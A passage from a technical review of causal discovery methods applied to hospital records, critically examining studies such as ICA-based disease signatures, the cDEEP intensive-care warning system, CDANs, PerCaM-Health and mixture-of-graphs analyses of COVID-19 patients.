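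The lung study relies on a weaker assumption about confounding. If an unrecorded factor affects many variables, ICA should recover it as a separate source. But a factor that affects only one source and the outcome could still confound the estimated effect. Smoking could be such a factor, because billing codes record it poorly. The COPD source had more than four times the effect of the nicotine dependence source. COPD may contribute to cancer directly, as Lasko and colleagues argue from other research, but it may also reflect how much a patient smoked. If uncoded smoking appears in the record mainly through COPD, ICA can't separate the two. *Sample-Specific Root Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2022) offers an extension for unobserved variables, but neither application used it.

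The order of events is also uncertain. In the lung study, the sources came before the cancer code, but many of the cancers were probably already growing by then. The lupus study used the last snapshot in each record, which for many patients would have been taken after years of treatment.

ICA may also rank causes badly even when all the assumptions hold. Strobl and Lasko simulated data with known causes and scored how well each method ranked them for each patient, with 1 as a perfect score. With 100 variables and 10,000 patients, their algorithm, which uses Direct LiNGAM to find the sources one at a time, scored 0.945, while ICA followed by a random forest scored 0.565. The comparison isn't exact, because the ICA version used a measure of importance other than Shapley values. Lasko, Still and colleagues say in *Unsupervised Discovery of Clinical Disease Signatures Using Probabilistic Independence*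 (2024), a preprint of the lung study, that Direct LiNGAM is generally more accurate but far too slow for a dataset as large as theirs.

The preprint also reports that the three types of prediction model differed in which sources mattered most, so at least two of them must often be wrong. The team considers the random forest's results the most clinically plausible. Judging results by their plausibility is a reasonable way to choose hypotheses, but it makes their agreement with medical knowledge weaker evidence for the method.

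Even with a correct Shapley value, a doctor may not know what to do. *A tutorial on discovering and quantifying the effect of latent causal sources* (Barbero-Mota, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) describes the values as estimates of individual treatment effects, but they are calculated for latent sources, which are not treatments. *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (Strobl, 2023) points out that the original definition of these root causes covers interventions but not the comparison clinicians make between a patient and an imagined typical person.

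A source for lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, shows the risk of reading the values as treatment effects. The source was among the top 20 causes of benign nodules, and the team rated the supporting evidence as strong, partly because lovastatin kills lung cancer cells in the laboratory. But people who take preventive drugs often look after their health in other ways that the record misses, such as seeing a doctor regularly. This healthy-user effect could explain the result, and only a trial could show whether prescribing the drug would help.

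### Sources that represent a clinic's habits

The fifth-ranked source for malignancy was named after the nodule but actually measured the length of the record. Every patient in the evaluation had exactly one nodule code, on the last day of data. The software calculates the rate of a rare code by dividing the number of occurrences by the length of the record. For a patient with the median record length in the malignant group (1,707 days), this gives 0.21 codes per year, compared with 0.16 for the benign group's median of 2,252 days. Patients with malignant nodules had shorter histories at Vanderbilt, perhaps because other hospitals had referred more of them. A short record does not cause cancer, and Lasko and colleagues accept that the source probably represents a workflow process.

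The group responds that a good method should separate habits from disease. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that any model trained on health records will pick up local practices, such as which doctor orders a test or which machine takes an X-ray. Removing these patterns could greatly reduce accuracy, so they propose isolating them instead. Barbero-Mota and colleagues present the maculopathy source as a successful example of this. ICA put the insurance habit in its own source, where a reader could recognise it.

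This works best for habits that have little to do with disease. If doctors order a test because they suspect lupus, the ordering depends on the disease, so ICA will tend to include it in the lupus signature. According to the tutorial, a source can mix disease and workflow. In the lung study, for example, breast cancer matched 19 signatures that differed mainly by treatment and course of illness. Lasko and colleagues say such differences might reflect doctors' preferences more than distinct forms of the disease. Habits can also be hard to recognise, as with the maculopathy source, which looked like an eye disease until someone read the notes.

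Both studies used only Vanderbilt's records. The preprint predicts that the signatures will not carry over to other hospitals, though the strengths of the underlying sources might. Researchers could learn sources separately at a hospital with different insurance rules and see which ones reappear. Insurance coding should look different there, while lupus nephritis should still affect the kidneys. But a source that reappeared could still reflect a habit the hospitals share, as may have happened with the two Minnesota health systems in the diabetes study.

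## cDEEP, an early warning system with a causal graph

The Atlanta team hoped to build an alarm from its event chains but did not. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese PLA General Hospital, designed cDEEP, an early warning system that contains a causal graph. They describe it in *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, a February 2025 preprint that does not appear to have a journal version. Yuxiao Cheng, the first author, is not the Cheng of the sepsis model with uncertain event times.

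cDEEP estimates a patient's risk of six outcomes in the next 24 hours: acute kidney injury, acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS, a severe form of lung failure), circulatory failure, delirium, sepsis and death. The data come from MIMIC-IV and eICU, a database of intensive care patients from many American hospitals, and cover 263,025 admissions. The 39 inputs are 36 vital signs, laboratory results and ventilator readings, plus age, gender and ethnicity. They do not include drugs or fluids.

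The team divided each stay into two-hour periods and kept the latest value in each. At every period, the network receives the past 14 days of data and makes a prediction, which gives about 74 predictions per patient. Most entries are empty. Creatinine is missing from 96% of the periods, lactate from 99% and even heart rate from 78%.

Cheng and colleagues left missing values unfilled and gave the network a marker for each variable that shows whether its value is missing. This avoids the false links that filling can create, but, as in the diabetes records, an edge from lactate to circulatory failure might mean only that someone was worried enough to measure lactate. They found only weak correlations between how often a variable was missing and its edge probabilities, which doesn't settle whether the network was using the measured values or the fact that someone had ordered the test.

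### Training the network and the graph in turn

The network has an encoder, which condenses the patient's history, and a separate decoder for each outcome. A set of switches controls which input variables the network can use for each outcome. Each switch has a probability p of being on, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as the probability that the variable is a direct cause of the outcome.

Training alternates between the network and the graph. To train the network, the algorithm sets the switches at random according to their current probabilities and adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions. To train the graph, it leaves the weights alone and adjusts the probabilities to minimise

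prediction error + λ · Σ p,

where the sum runs over all the switches and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. (A switch that is either on or off can't change in small steps, so this stage uses a smooth approximation.) After 20 of the 50 rounds of training, the algorithm fixes the graph, using a probability of 0.9 as the threshold for an edge.

A simplified calculation for a single switch shows what the probabilities measure. Suppose the switch controls whether the network sees chloride when it predicts circulatory failure. Let L₁ be the average prediction error with chloride and L₀ the error without it. If nothing else changes, the algorithm minimises

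p · L₁ + (1 − p) · L₀ + λp.

Raising p lowers this total only if L₀ − L₁ is greater than λ. Say λ is 0.001 and the error without chloride is 0.500. If chloride reduces the error to 0.496, the gain of 0.004 exceeds the penalty and p rises towards 1. If chloride reduces the error only to 0.4995, p falls towards 0. A final value of 0.95 therefore means that chloride improved the predictions by more than the penalty, not that it has a 95% chance of being a cause.

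The penalty can also lead the algorithm to drop one of two inputs that carry nearly the same information. For example, cDEEP receives blood pressure from both an arterial line and a cuff. If either is enough, the algorithm will tend to keep whichever predicts better in the training data. *Causal Regularization* (2019) recommends stronger penalties for causal models than for prediction alone, but warns that this does not solve the hard problems of causal inference.

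cDEEP learns two graphs in this way. The variable-to-outcome graph has arrows from the inputs to the six outcomes. The variable-to-variable graph has arrows among the inputs, which the algorithm learns by predicting each variable's next value from the recorded histories. Joining the two graphs produces paths such as chloride → urea nitrogen → circulatory failure.

The combined graph leaves out some important relationships because Cheng and colleagues assume that an outcome can't affect the input variables or a later outcome. For example, the graph can't contain an arrow from sepsis to kidney injury or from circulatory failure to death. The algorithm also divides the 14 days into one-day blocks and gives each block a single probability, so an edge can't show whether an effect takes two hours or twenty.

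### Accuracy on the six outcomes

In held-out patients aged 75 or under, cDEEP predicted kidney injury with an AUROC of 0.915 and an AUPRC of 0.823. For death, the AUROC was similar at 0.906, but the AUPRC was much lower, at 0.194. Only 0.9% of prediction points were followed by death within 24 hours, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.009. cDEEP does far better than chance, but an AUPRC of 0.194 still means that most alarms would be false at many thresholds.

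The results for ARDS look like the reverse, with an AUROC of only 0.688 and an AUPRC of 0.852. Diagnosing ARDS requires the ratio of oxygen in the arterial blood to oxygen in the inhaled air, and the team discarded the 94.4% of prediction points where this ratio was not measured in the next 24 hours. The paper's supplement, *Causally-distilled Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, gives the share of points that are positive or have no label, so one can calculate how common each outcome is among the remaining points.

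| Outcome | Points with no label | Positive share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 17.5% | 30% |
| ARDS | 94.4% | 75% |
| Circulatory failure | 78.3% | 54% |
| Death | 0% | 0.9% |
| Delirium | 82.7% | 27% |
| Sepsis | 88.4% | 28% |

Random guessing would therefore give an AUPRC of about 0.75 for ARDS. Cheng and colleagues call 0.852 decent and say it validates the model's ability to predict, but the improvement over chance is small.

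Discarding unlabelled points also changes which patients the test covers. Doctors mostly measure arterial oxygen when they are concerned about a patient's breathing, so the ARDS figures mainly describe patients whose breathing was already a concern. An alarm on a ward would also monitor everyone else, and the study can't show how accurate it would be for them.

The team used every available window in the hospital stay, so some of the positive points probably came after the outcome had begun. Predicting that a patient with kidney injury today will still have it tomorrow is fairly easy and gives no early warning. A fairer test would count only patients who did not yet have the condition.

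A model with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* compared models across three groups of patients. With the model that had the highest AUROC (0.961), staff had to evaluate between 17.6 and 564 alerts for each true case, compared with at most 2.4 for a model with an AUROC of 0.924.

### Creatinine as a cause of kidney injury

cDEEP lists creatinine among the causes of kidney injury, but creatinine is part of the definition. The study uses criteria from KDIGO, an international organisation that writes guidelines on kidney disease. As *Artificial intelligence in the management of acute kidney injury after cardiac surgery* (2026) summarises them for surgical patients, the diagnosis requires creatinine to rise by at least 0.3 mg/dL or 50% within 48 hours, or urine output to stay below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour for at least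 six hours.

Suppose two patients both have a usual creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, so either would meet the criteria for diagnosis at 1.3. This morning, one has a value of 1.25 and the other 1.0. The first patient needs a further rise of only 0.05 to be diagnosed, while the second needs a rise of 0.3. Today's creatinine predicts tomorrow's diagnosis partly because the diagnosis is calculated from creatinine.

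Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter less blood. Removing it by dialysis would not heal the kidneys, and under the study's definition, starting dialysis counts as severe kidney injury in itself.

The circularity is only partial, because the label depends on future values and a rise that has already begun is evidence about the kidneys. An alarm should use that evidence, but it is a mistake to present creatinine as a cause that a doctor could act on.

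Other outcomes have the same problem. The study defines circulatory failure by lactate and mean arterial pressure, and both are inputs. It identifies sepsis using the SOFA score, which also includes creatinine and blood pressure.

Cheng and colleagues defend the selected variables using medical knowledge, but their descriptions mostly fit signs of illness. For kidney injury, they write that creatinine "reflects renal dysfunction", that lactate "signals tissue hypoxia" and that lactate dehydrogenase (an enzyme that damaged cells release) "indicates renal and systemic injury". The exception is ventilator pressure, which they say reduces blood flow to the kidneys, and this edge is also relevant to clinical use.

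Removing the kidney markers from the inputs would reduce the circularity. *From haemodynamics to kidney risk* describes two models trained on MIMIC-IV, one with creatinine and urea nitrogen and one without either. If cDEEP's search also excluded them, any edge into kidney injury would at least have to come from a variable other than a test of kidney function.

### When changing an input changes the prediction

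cDEEP uses a neural version of Granger causality. Variable x_i counts as a cause of outcome y if there is some other value x_i′ for which

f(x_1, …, x_i′, …, x_N) ≠ f(x_1, …, x_i, …, x_N),

where f is the trained network's prediction. In words, the variable is a cause if changing the input changes the output.

Granger's original test compares the errors of two models, whereas the neural definition depends on how a particular network behaves. Two networks could predict equally well, one using blood pressure from the arterial line and the other using cuff pressure, and the definition would identify different causes for each. Neural networks also seldom ignore an input completely, so almost every variable would count as a cause without the sparsity penalty.

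To show how much each cause matters for one patient, cDEEP calculates what Cheng and colleagues call the controlled direct effect:

CDE = f(x_1, …, x_i, …, x_N) − f(x_1, …, x_i′, …, x_N).

In epidemiology, a controlled direct effect compares outcomes under two interventions that set one variable to different values and hold other specified variables fixed. cDEEP's version compares two outputs of a network after an edit to one of its inputs.

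For the imaginary patient whose inflammation raised both heart rate and creatinine, the calculated effect on creatinine of a heart rate of 100 instead of 80 would be 0.32 mg/dL, although the real effect is zero.

Even if the record contained every common cause, the edited input could combine values that no real patient would have. cDEEP receives systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure as separate variables. A patient with a pressure of 120/80 has a mean of about 93, but the calculation might lower the mean to 60 and leave the other two unchanged. The network's training data contains no such case, so its output for that input is unreliable.

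Treatments also tend to change several variables at once. A vasopressor raises all three pressures, and it may slow the heart and alter blood flow to the kidneys. A calculation that changes one number and holds the rest fixed leaves out much of what the drug does. A doctor deciding whether to give the drug needs to know its total effect, including any harm.

The same researchers had made an even stronger claim for an earlier system called REACT, which predicts kidney injury after heart surgery. *Ultra-efficient causal deep learning for Dynamic CSA-AKI Detection Using Minimal Variables*, a 2023 preprint by Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, compares REACT's "simulated interventions" to randomised controlled trials. In a trial, researchers assign a treatment and observe what happens to the patient. REACT changes the inputs to a network, while the patient's recorded outcome stays the same. This can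 show which inputs the network needs but gives no new information about how a patient would respond.

### From chloride to urea nitrogen to circulatory failure

Cheng and colleagues use the path chloride → urea nitrogen → circulatory failure to illustrate how cDEEP explains a prediction. They suggest that if a direct cause is hard to treat, a doctor can follow the path backwards to an earlier cause that is easier to change. Here, that would mean adjusting chloride to lower urea nitrogen and so prevent circulatory failure.

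The arrow from urea nitrogen to circulatory failure is the least convincing part of the causal graph. Urea is a waste product that the kidneys remove, and its level rises when they receive too little blood. Someone whose circulation is beginning to fail may therefore have high urea nitrogen before lactate or blood pressure crosses the study's threshold. That makes urea nitrogen a useful warning sign but a poor target for treatment. Dialysis would lower it quickly but often lowers blood pressure too.

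The arrow from chloride to urea nitrogen is more plausible, since high-chloride fluids may affect the kidneys. But treatment could also produce it. Suppose a patient's blood pressure starts to fall. A doctor gives saline, which raises chloride, while the poor circulation reduces blood flow to the kidneys and raises urea nitrogen. Later the patient meets the definition of circulatory failure. The record would contain all three events in the order of the path, even if chloride had no effect on urea nitrogen and urea nitrogen had no effect on the circulation. cDEEP receives blood pressure data, which could account for some of this pattern, but it doesn't receive data on the saline.

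Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Intensive Care Unit Patients Using Causal SurvivalNet*, studied chloride at admission as a predictor of death in hospital. A variable can be a useful predictor even if correcting it would not help the patient. To learn whether changing chloride protects the kidneys or the circulation, researchers would have to compare patients who received different fluids, preferably in a randomised trial.

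The path also misrepresents how cDEEP reached its prediction. The network calculates the risk of circulatory failure from the measured urea nitrogen and the other inputs in the variable-to-outcome graph. It does not first predict urea nitrogen from chloride. If chloride has no direct arrow to circulatory failure, changing the chloride entry would not affect the predicted risk. The arrow from chloride to urea nitrogen comes from a separate prediction task, and the display later joins it to the arrow from urea nitrogen to circulatory failure.

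### What the display can offer a doctor

The case for cDEEP's interpretability is stronger if the graph is read as a description of its prediction model. Most explanation tools start with a model that uses every input, then estimate how much each one mattered. cDEEP removes inputs during training, so a doctor can be certain that a variable with no arrow to an outcome played no part in predicting it.

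According to the paper, the average number of inputs falls from 39 to 18.5, though its figures for the six outcomes range from 17 to 27 and average 22. Dropping older measurements as well reduces the total input data by 80.1%. A hospital could use such a model with fewer tests, and a doctor would have fewer values to check when an alarm seemed wrong.

The "controlled direct effect" is also useful as a measure of what the network responds to. If a high risk depends mainly on one unusual blood pressure reading, a nurse can repeat the measurement. The web display shows which values are above or below average and how strongly each one influences the prediction. Cheng and colleagues point out that earlier explanations showed only the link between each variable and the outcome. The arrows among the variables also show which measurements tend to precede others, which could suggest research questions.

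The supplement is more cautious than the main paper about what these arrows mean. It says the results "may not be strictly 'causal' in the clinical sense" and should guide further investigation, whereas the main paper presents the paths as a way to find targets for intervention. *Developing Parsimonious Models of Acute Brain Dysfunction for Critically Ill Children* (Perez Claudio, Horvat and colleagues, 2026) also learns a causal structure and uses it to build models with fewer inputs, but it calls the results "causal hypotheses", a term that would also suit cDEEP's arrows.

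### Whether causal inputs generalise better

Cheng and colleagues' second reason for using only causal inputs is that the model should remain accurate in new groups of patients. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) argues that the function relating an outcome to its direct causes stays the same if someone intervenes on the inputs, while the link between the outcome and its symptoms can change. For example, a model that uses swollen ankles to recognise heart failure would miss cases in a hospital where everyone at risk takes a drug that reduces swelling, but a model based on the causes of heart failure would not.

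The theorem in the cDEEP paper makes this precise. Let Pa(Y) be the direct causes of outcome Y. The theorem states that the prediction

f*(X) = E[Y | Pa(Y)]

has the smallest possible worst-case error, where the error is the average of (Y − f(X))² in a new population and the worst case is the population where this is largest.

The theorem assumes that the learned graph is the true causal graph, so it can't be evidence that the graph is correct. It also needs the relationship between the causes and the outcome to stay the same in the new population, but as written it allows that population to have any distribution. If the causes could have completely different effects, the safest prediction for a yes-or-no outcome would be 0.5 for everyone. The surrounding text supplies the missing condition by assuming that populations differ only because of interventions on the variables, which leave the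 direct effects on the outcome unchanged.

Unrecorded causes can break this condition even when every arrow in the graph is correct. Suppose low blood pressure leads to kidney injury in 50% of frail patients and 20% of others, and nobody records frailty. If the model is trained on younger patients, 20% of whom are frail, it learns that low blood pressure carries a 26% risk of kidney injury. If 60% of older patients are frail, their true risk is 38%, so the model's prediction for them is too low even though low blood pressure is a cause in both groups. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* avoids this problem by assuming that the data include all the causes.

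Cheng and colleagues tested generalisation by training on patients aged 75 or under and testing on 71,012 admissions of patients aged 76 or over. If age affects the risk, this test is hard because the network has to extrapolate to ages outside its training data, which the theorem does not cover. But it is not external validation, because the training data came from younger patients in the same databases.

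They compared cDEEP with a version that went through the same early training and then received all 39 inputs. They also tested four other methods, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a prediction rule that works equally well across groups in the training data. The table gives the AUROC for the older patients.

| Outcome | cDEEP, causal inputs only | cDEEP, all inputs | IRM, all inputs |
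|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 0.866 | 0.878 | 0.873 |
| ARDS | 0.651 | 0.659 | 0.636 |
| Circulatory failure | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.824 |
| Death | 0.869 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| Delirium | 0.734 | 0.736 | 0.730 |
| Sepsis | 0.952 | 0.958 | 0.955 |

The version with all the inputs did better on five of the six outcomes. The team repeated the test by training on earlier admissions and testing on those after 2014. Across both tests and both measures (AUROC and AUPRC), the version with all the inputs did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. The largest difference was for sepsis in the later admissions, where the AUPRC was 0.836 with all the inputs and 0.716 with only the causal inputs. An ordinary network trained with dropout, a standard technique that switches off parts of the network at random, reached 0.784.

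Cheng and colleagues explain that the other variables may contain information that the causal ones don't fully capture. This is reasonable and consistent with the theorem, which concerns the worst possible population, while older patients in the same databases may be a fairly mild change in population. Still, the experiment gives no sign that dropping the supposedly non-causal inputs helped.

Both versions of cDEEP beat the other methods in most comparisons, but the reason may have little to do with causation. Switching inputs on and off at random during training keeps a network from depending too heavily on any one input, much as dropout does. Some of the other methods may also have been poorly tuned. GroupDRO, for example, had an AUROC of 0.863 for kidney injury in the older patients but only 0.639 in the later admissions, far below the 0.884 of the network with dropout. A useful control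 would be to train cDEEP with the same number of inputs chosen by an ordinary measure of predictive value.

REACT had a stronger test, on 16,987 patients at three hospitals that had contributed no training data. Zhong and colleagues reduced its inputs to age and five blood tests. It reached an average AUROC of 0.92, with a median drop of 0.008 from the original hospitals. According to the review of kidney injury after heart surgery, the published version covers seven groups with more than 63,000 patients in total.

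Those results show that a small model can work well at several hospitals, but they don't show that its inputs are causes. One of the blood tests is creatinine, which helps define kidney injury. Hospitals all apply the same formula, so the link between today's creatinine and tomorrow's diagnosis should be stable across them. Ordinary networks trained on the same six inputs did worse than REACT, which Zhong and colleagues attribute partly to REACT's dropout-like sampling.

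The obvious next step for cDEEP is to test it on whole hospitals held out of training, which eICU would allow. *CRISP*, a model that uses a causal graph to predict deaths in intensive care, was developed on MIMIC-III and evaluated on MIMIC-IV and a dataset from a different source. The evaluation on the other source is more informative because both versions of MIMIC come from the same Boston hospital.

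### One graph, without treatments

cDEEP uses the same graph for every patient and for every moment of a stay. The displayed effects vary with a patient's values, but the arrows do not. Cheng and colleagues assume a fixed structure because they do not have enough dense data to learn a separate set of causes for each point in time. A patient who is breathing alone therefore has the same arrows into respiratory rate as one whose ventilator sets it.

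Treatment can even change the label without improving the patient's condition. Under the definition in the supplement, a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 60 and normal lactate is in circulatory failure if they are not receiving a vasopressor. If a doctor starts one and the pressure stays at 60, the patient no longer meets the definition. cDEEP doesn't receive vasopressor use as an input, so it can only predict this change from the measurements that usually lead doctors to prescribe the drug.

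Cheng and colleagues leave treatments out of cDEEP, but they hope a future version will suggest ones that could work. Adding drugs and fluids to the inputs would let the network account for some of the patterns that treatment creates. It would also introduce confounding by indication, unless the inputs included doctors' reasons for giving each treatment.

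## Graphs that vary between patients and over time

cDEEP's arrows are the same for every patient and every hour, but causal relationships in a sick body can change. In a healthy brain, the vessels widen or narrow to keep blood flow steady when blood pressure changes. A severe injury can disable this control, so that flow begins to depend on pressure. Treatments can do the same, as when a beta blocker weakens the link between pain and heart rate.

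Feedback also complicates causal discovery. *Causal Discovery with a Mixture of DAGs* (Strobl, 2019) uses the thyroid as an example. Thyroid stimulating hormone makes the gland release the hormone T4, which then suppresses thyroid stimulating hormone. A single blood sample may reflect either half of this loop. Strobl therefore treats a dataset as a mixture of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), which are causal graphs without loops. Each sample comes from one of the graphs, but the record doesn't show which.

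### How pooling hides some edges and creates others

Patients can also respond to the same treatment in opposite ways. ALVEOLI, a trial in patients with ARDS, compared lower and higher positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), the pressure a ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath. Researchers later divided the patients into two types by clinical and biological characteristics. *The discovery of biological subphenotypes in ARDS* gives the share of each type who died within 90 days. The table applies those percentages to invented group sizes.

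| | Deaths with lower PEEP | Deaths with higher PEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (1,100 patients in each arm) | 176 (16%) | 264 (24%) |
| Type 2 (800 patients in each arm) | 408 (51%) | 320 (40%) |
| Everyone (1,900 patients in each arm) | 584 (30.7%) | 584 (30.7%) |

Higher PEEP harms patients of one type and helps patients of the other, but it makes no difference in the pooled data. The PC algorithm would therefore remove the edge from PEEP to death in its first round of tests, before it conditions on any third variable. Recording each patient's type would not prevent this, so the analyst would have to run the algorithm on each type separately.

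*Longitudinal phenotypes in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome* divides the patients of the same trial into three classes and again finds opposite effects. In one class, 13 of 55 patients died within 60 days with lower PEEP, compared with 13 of 24 with higher PEEP. In another, mortality was lower with higher PEEP. The first comparison includes only 79 patients, and such small numbers are a common problem when researchers divide patients into groups.

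Pooling can also create an edge. Suppose kidney and liver abnormalities are unrelated within each of two equally large groups, but each occurs in 20% of one group and 60% of the other. In the pooled data, 50% of patients with a kidney abnormality also have a liver abnormality, compared with 33% of the rest. *Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (2024) calls such edges "emergent" because they connect variables that no single group's graph connects. In an example from *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (Mazaheri, Gordon and colleagues, 2023), a hidden group label affects all six variables, and every pair becomes statistically dependent.

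An existing algorithm, FCI, can sometimes handle graphs that differ between groups of patients. *Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs* (2020) proves that FCI recovers the union of the groups' graphs if causes and effects keep a consistent order across groups, a condition that the thyroid loop violates.

### The cost of learning separate graphs

The obvious remedy is to learn a separate graph for each type of patient, each individual or each phase of illness, but each graph is then learned from less data. Suppose a record has 20 variables, and an algorithm tests each of the 190 pairs once. Of those pairs, 20 have a real link, with a correlation of 0.2.

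| Readings for each graph | Significance level | Real links found | False links | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 19.5 | 1.7 | 8% |
| 50 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.7 | 42% |
| 50 | 10% | 8.0 | 17 | 68% |

With a tenth of the data, the algorithm misses most of the real links but reports as many false ones as before. Relaxing the significance level recovers some of the real links and adds even more false ones. These results assume independent readings, but successive readings from one patient resemble each other and carry less information, so results on real patient data would probably be worse.

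Two patients with identical physiology would also get different graphs. With 50 readings each and a 1% significance level, their graphs would share an average of only 0.3 of the 20 real links. This could explain some of the variation among the 98 brain haemorrhage patients, whose records the researchers had also split into two phases.

Psychiatric researchers face the same problem when they build symptom networks from repeated reports. *The network approach to psychopathology* reports large differences between the networks of 30 people with psychosis and warns against inferring one person's mechanisms from group data. But *Robustness, Generalizability, and Heterogeneity of Dynamic Networks of Psychopathology* points out that earlier evidence for such differences came from looking at estimated networks, a method that can't separate real differences from noise.

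### CDANs: adding time to the graph

*CDANs* (Ferdous, Hasan and Gani, 2023) keeps the data together and adds time as a variable. Suppose a patient's heart rate and creatinine both fall during a week of recovery, although neither affects the other. An algorithm designed for data with stable averages may link them because they fall together. If it compares only measurements from the same stage of recovery, the link disappears.

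CDANs starts with a PCMCI-style search for lagged causes. It then connects all the variables at the current moment to each other and to time, and removes a connection if its two ends are independent given some set of other variables. If a variable's connection to time remains, CDANs labels the variable a "changing module", meaning its behaviour changes over time in a way the other variables don't explain.

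Changes over time can reveal the direction of edges within one time step. If X causes Y, a change in what drives X should not alter how Y responds to X. When both variables change, CDANs chooses the direction for which changes in what drives the cause are more independent of changes in how the effect responds to it.

The method assumes that hidden influences change smoothly over time. This might hold for a gradual recovery, but not for a sudden change such as a nurse starting a drug. The method also outputs a single graph, which marks the variables that change but does not show which edges appear or disappear.

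The simulations did not test changing edges either. One variable, for example, followed

X₂(t) = 0.8 · X₁(t − 1) + 1.5 · sin(t/50) + noise.

The sine wave moves the average of X₂ up and down, but the effect of X₁ stays at 0.8. In the simulations with eight variables, CDANs found 73% to 82% of the true edges, compared with 55% to 73% for PCMCI+, the version of PCMCI that allows edges within a time step. However, 53% to 58% of CDANs' edges were false, compared with 14% to 43% for PCMCI+. Ferdous and colleagues nevertheless say that CDANs has a lower false discovery rate.

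They also ran CDANs on 12 variables from ventilated patients in MIMIC-III, recorded every four hours for up to two weeks. It identified the oxygen concentration and the volume of each breath as changing. This result is plausible because staff adjust both on the ventilator, but it describes treatment more than physiology.

The team used an earlier graph as the reference, built by a vote among seven algorithms and corrected using medical knowledge. Ignoring edge direction, CDANs matched three of the reference graph's 11 edges and reported five edges that were not in it. PCMCI+ matched one. Neither result is encouraging, though the reference graph may itself contain errors shared by the seven algorithms.

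### PerCaM-Health: small adjustments to a shared graph

Khatibi, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *PerCaM-Health*, try to get the stability of a population graph and the detail of a personal one. They first learn a graph from all patients by predicting each variable from earlier values:

x̂(t) = Σ x(t − ℓ) · (A ∘ B_ℓ),

where the sum runs over the lags ℓ. The table A gives every possible edge a weight between 0 and 1, and B_ℓ holds the size and sign of each effect at lag ℓ. As in DYNOTEARS, training penalises loops and unnecessary edges. It also penalises edges that contradict medical knowledge.

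The second step adjusts the weights for one patient. A regression on that patient's data estimates how strongly each population-level cause predicts its effect one step later. If W is the population weight of an edge and β is the patient's coefficient, the new weight is

W + 0.2 · β · W,

with the change limited to 0.05 in either direction. The algorithm then drops edges with weights below 0.12. In the third step, it repeats the regression in overlapping windows of 14 time steps. Each window can move a weight by up to 0.08, and the algorithm blends the result with the previous window's to smooth out noise.

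These limits stop a few odd readings from substantially changing a patient's graph, but they also allow little variation between patients' graphs. An edge with a population weight of 0.17 or more stays in every patient's graph, regardless of that patient's data. An edge in a patient's graph can disappear from a window only if its weight is below 0.13. No patient's graph can gain an edge that the population graph lacks, and Khatibi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may therefore miss rare mechanisms.

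The sign of each effect also comes from the population. PerCaM-Health therefore couldn't represent the two types of ARDS patient, because higher PEEP would have to raise the risk of death for everyone or lower it for everyone. In the published formula, β is also negative if exercise lowers a patient's glucose, so a stronger benefit makes the edge from exercise to glucose weaker, though the software may ignore the sign.

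All the evidence for PerCaM-Health is synthetic. Khatibi and colleagues generated their benchmark from equations, without patient data, though they call it "semi-synthetic". It contains 120 simulated patients, 60 time steps and six variables: steps walked, sleep, adherence to treatment, stress, inflammation and glucose. Seven edges count as correct. F1 in the table combines precision and recall into one score.

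| Graph | Edges | False edges | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population graph | 15.0 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Separate graph for each patient | 10.3 | 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| PerCaM-Health | 7.4 | 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

DYNOTEARS scored an F1 of 0.72, the best methods that learn one structure for the whole population scored 0.80, and an earlier personalised method scored 0.89. Learning each patient's graph separately scored 0.84, higher than every population-level method, although Khatibi and colleagues motivate their approach by arguing that separate graphs are unreliable. The test data, with sixty complete readings of six variables, were probably easier than data from most hospital stays.

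The benchmark can't show whether PerCaM-Health detects real differences between patients, because all 120 patients have the same seven edges. The paper describes edge strengths as varying between patients and over time, but the coefficients in the published equations are the same for everyone. The variation is mainly in baselines and average levels. The equations also include effects of adherence on inflammation and of inflammation on stress, but these are not among the seven edges counted as correct, so a method that found them would score lower.

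Most of the patient graphs' improvement over the population graph comes from removing false edges, and a stricter cutoff might have achieved much of that without any personal data. The population graph kept edges with weights as low as 0.04, while the patient graphs dropped everything below 0.12. Applying the 0.12 cutoff to the population graph would test this.

PerCaM-Health also predicted the direction of a change in glucose correctly in 96% of cases, compared with 71% for a population average. This result is close to circular, because the calculation takes the expected direction of each relationship as an input and the test checks whether the prediction has that direction.

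### A mixture of graphs for COVID-19 patients

In *Causal discovery and inference in COVID-19*, Abdollahi, Rezaei Ghahroodi and Mansourian (2026) studied 1,937 patients admitted to Khorshid Hospital in Isfahan, Iran, early in the pandemic. The data include earlier illnesses, laboratory results at admission, the total dose of each drug, and outcomes such as intensive care and death. They also include symptoms at admission and at one, four and 12 weeks after discharge.

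The method extends Strobl's algorithm, Causal Inference over Mixtures (CIM), to data that combine measurements with yes-or-no variables. CIM allows causal graphs to differ between patients, but it returns one summary graph that combines the relationships from the whole mixture. It doesn't sort patients into groups or give anyone a personal graph. This avoids dividing the data, but a doctor can't tell which relationships apply to a particular patient.

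On an edge between A and B, an arrowhead at B means that B does not cause A. A tail at A means that A causes B, directly or through other variables, or that A affects who gets into the dataset. As in FCI, an edge with two arrowheads indicates an unrecorded common cause.

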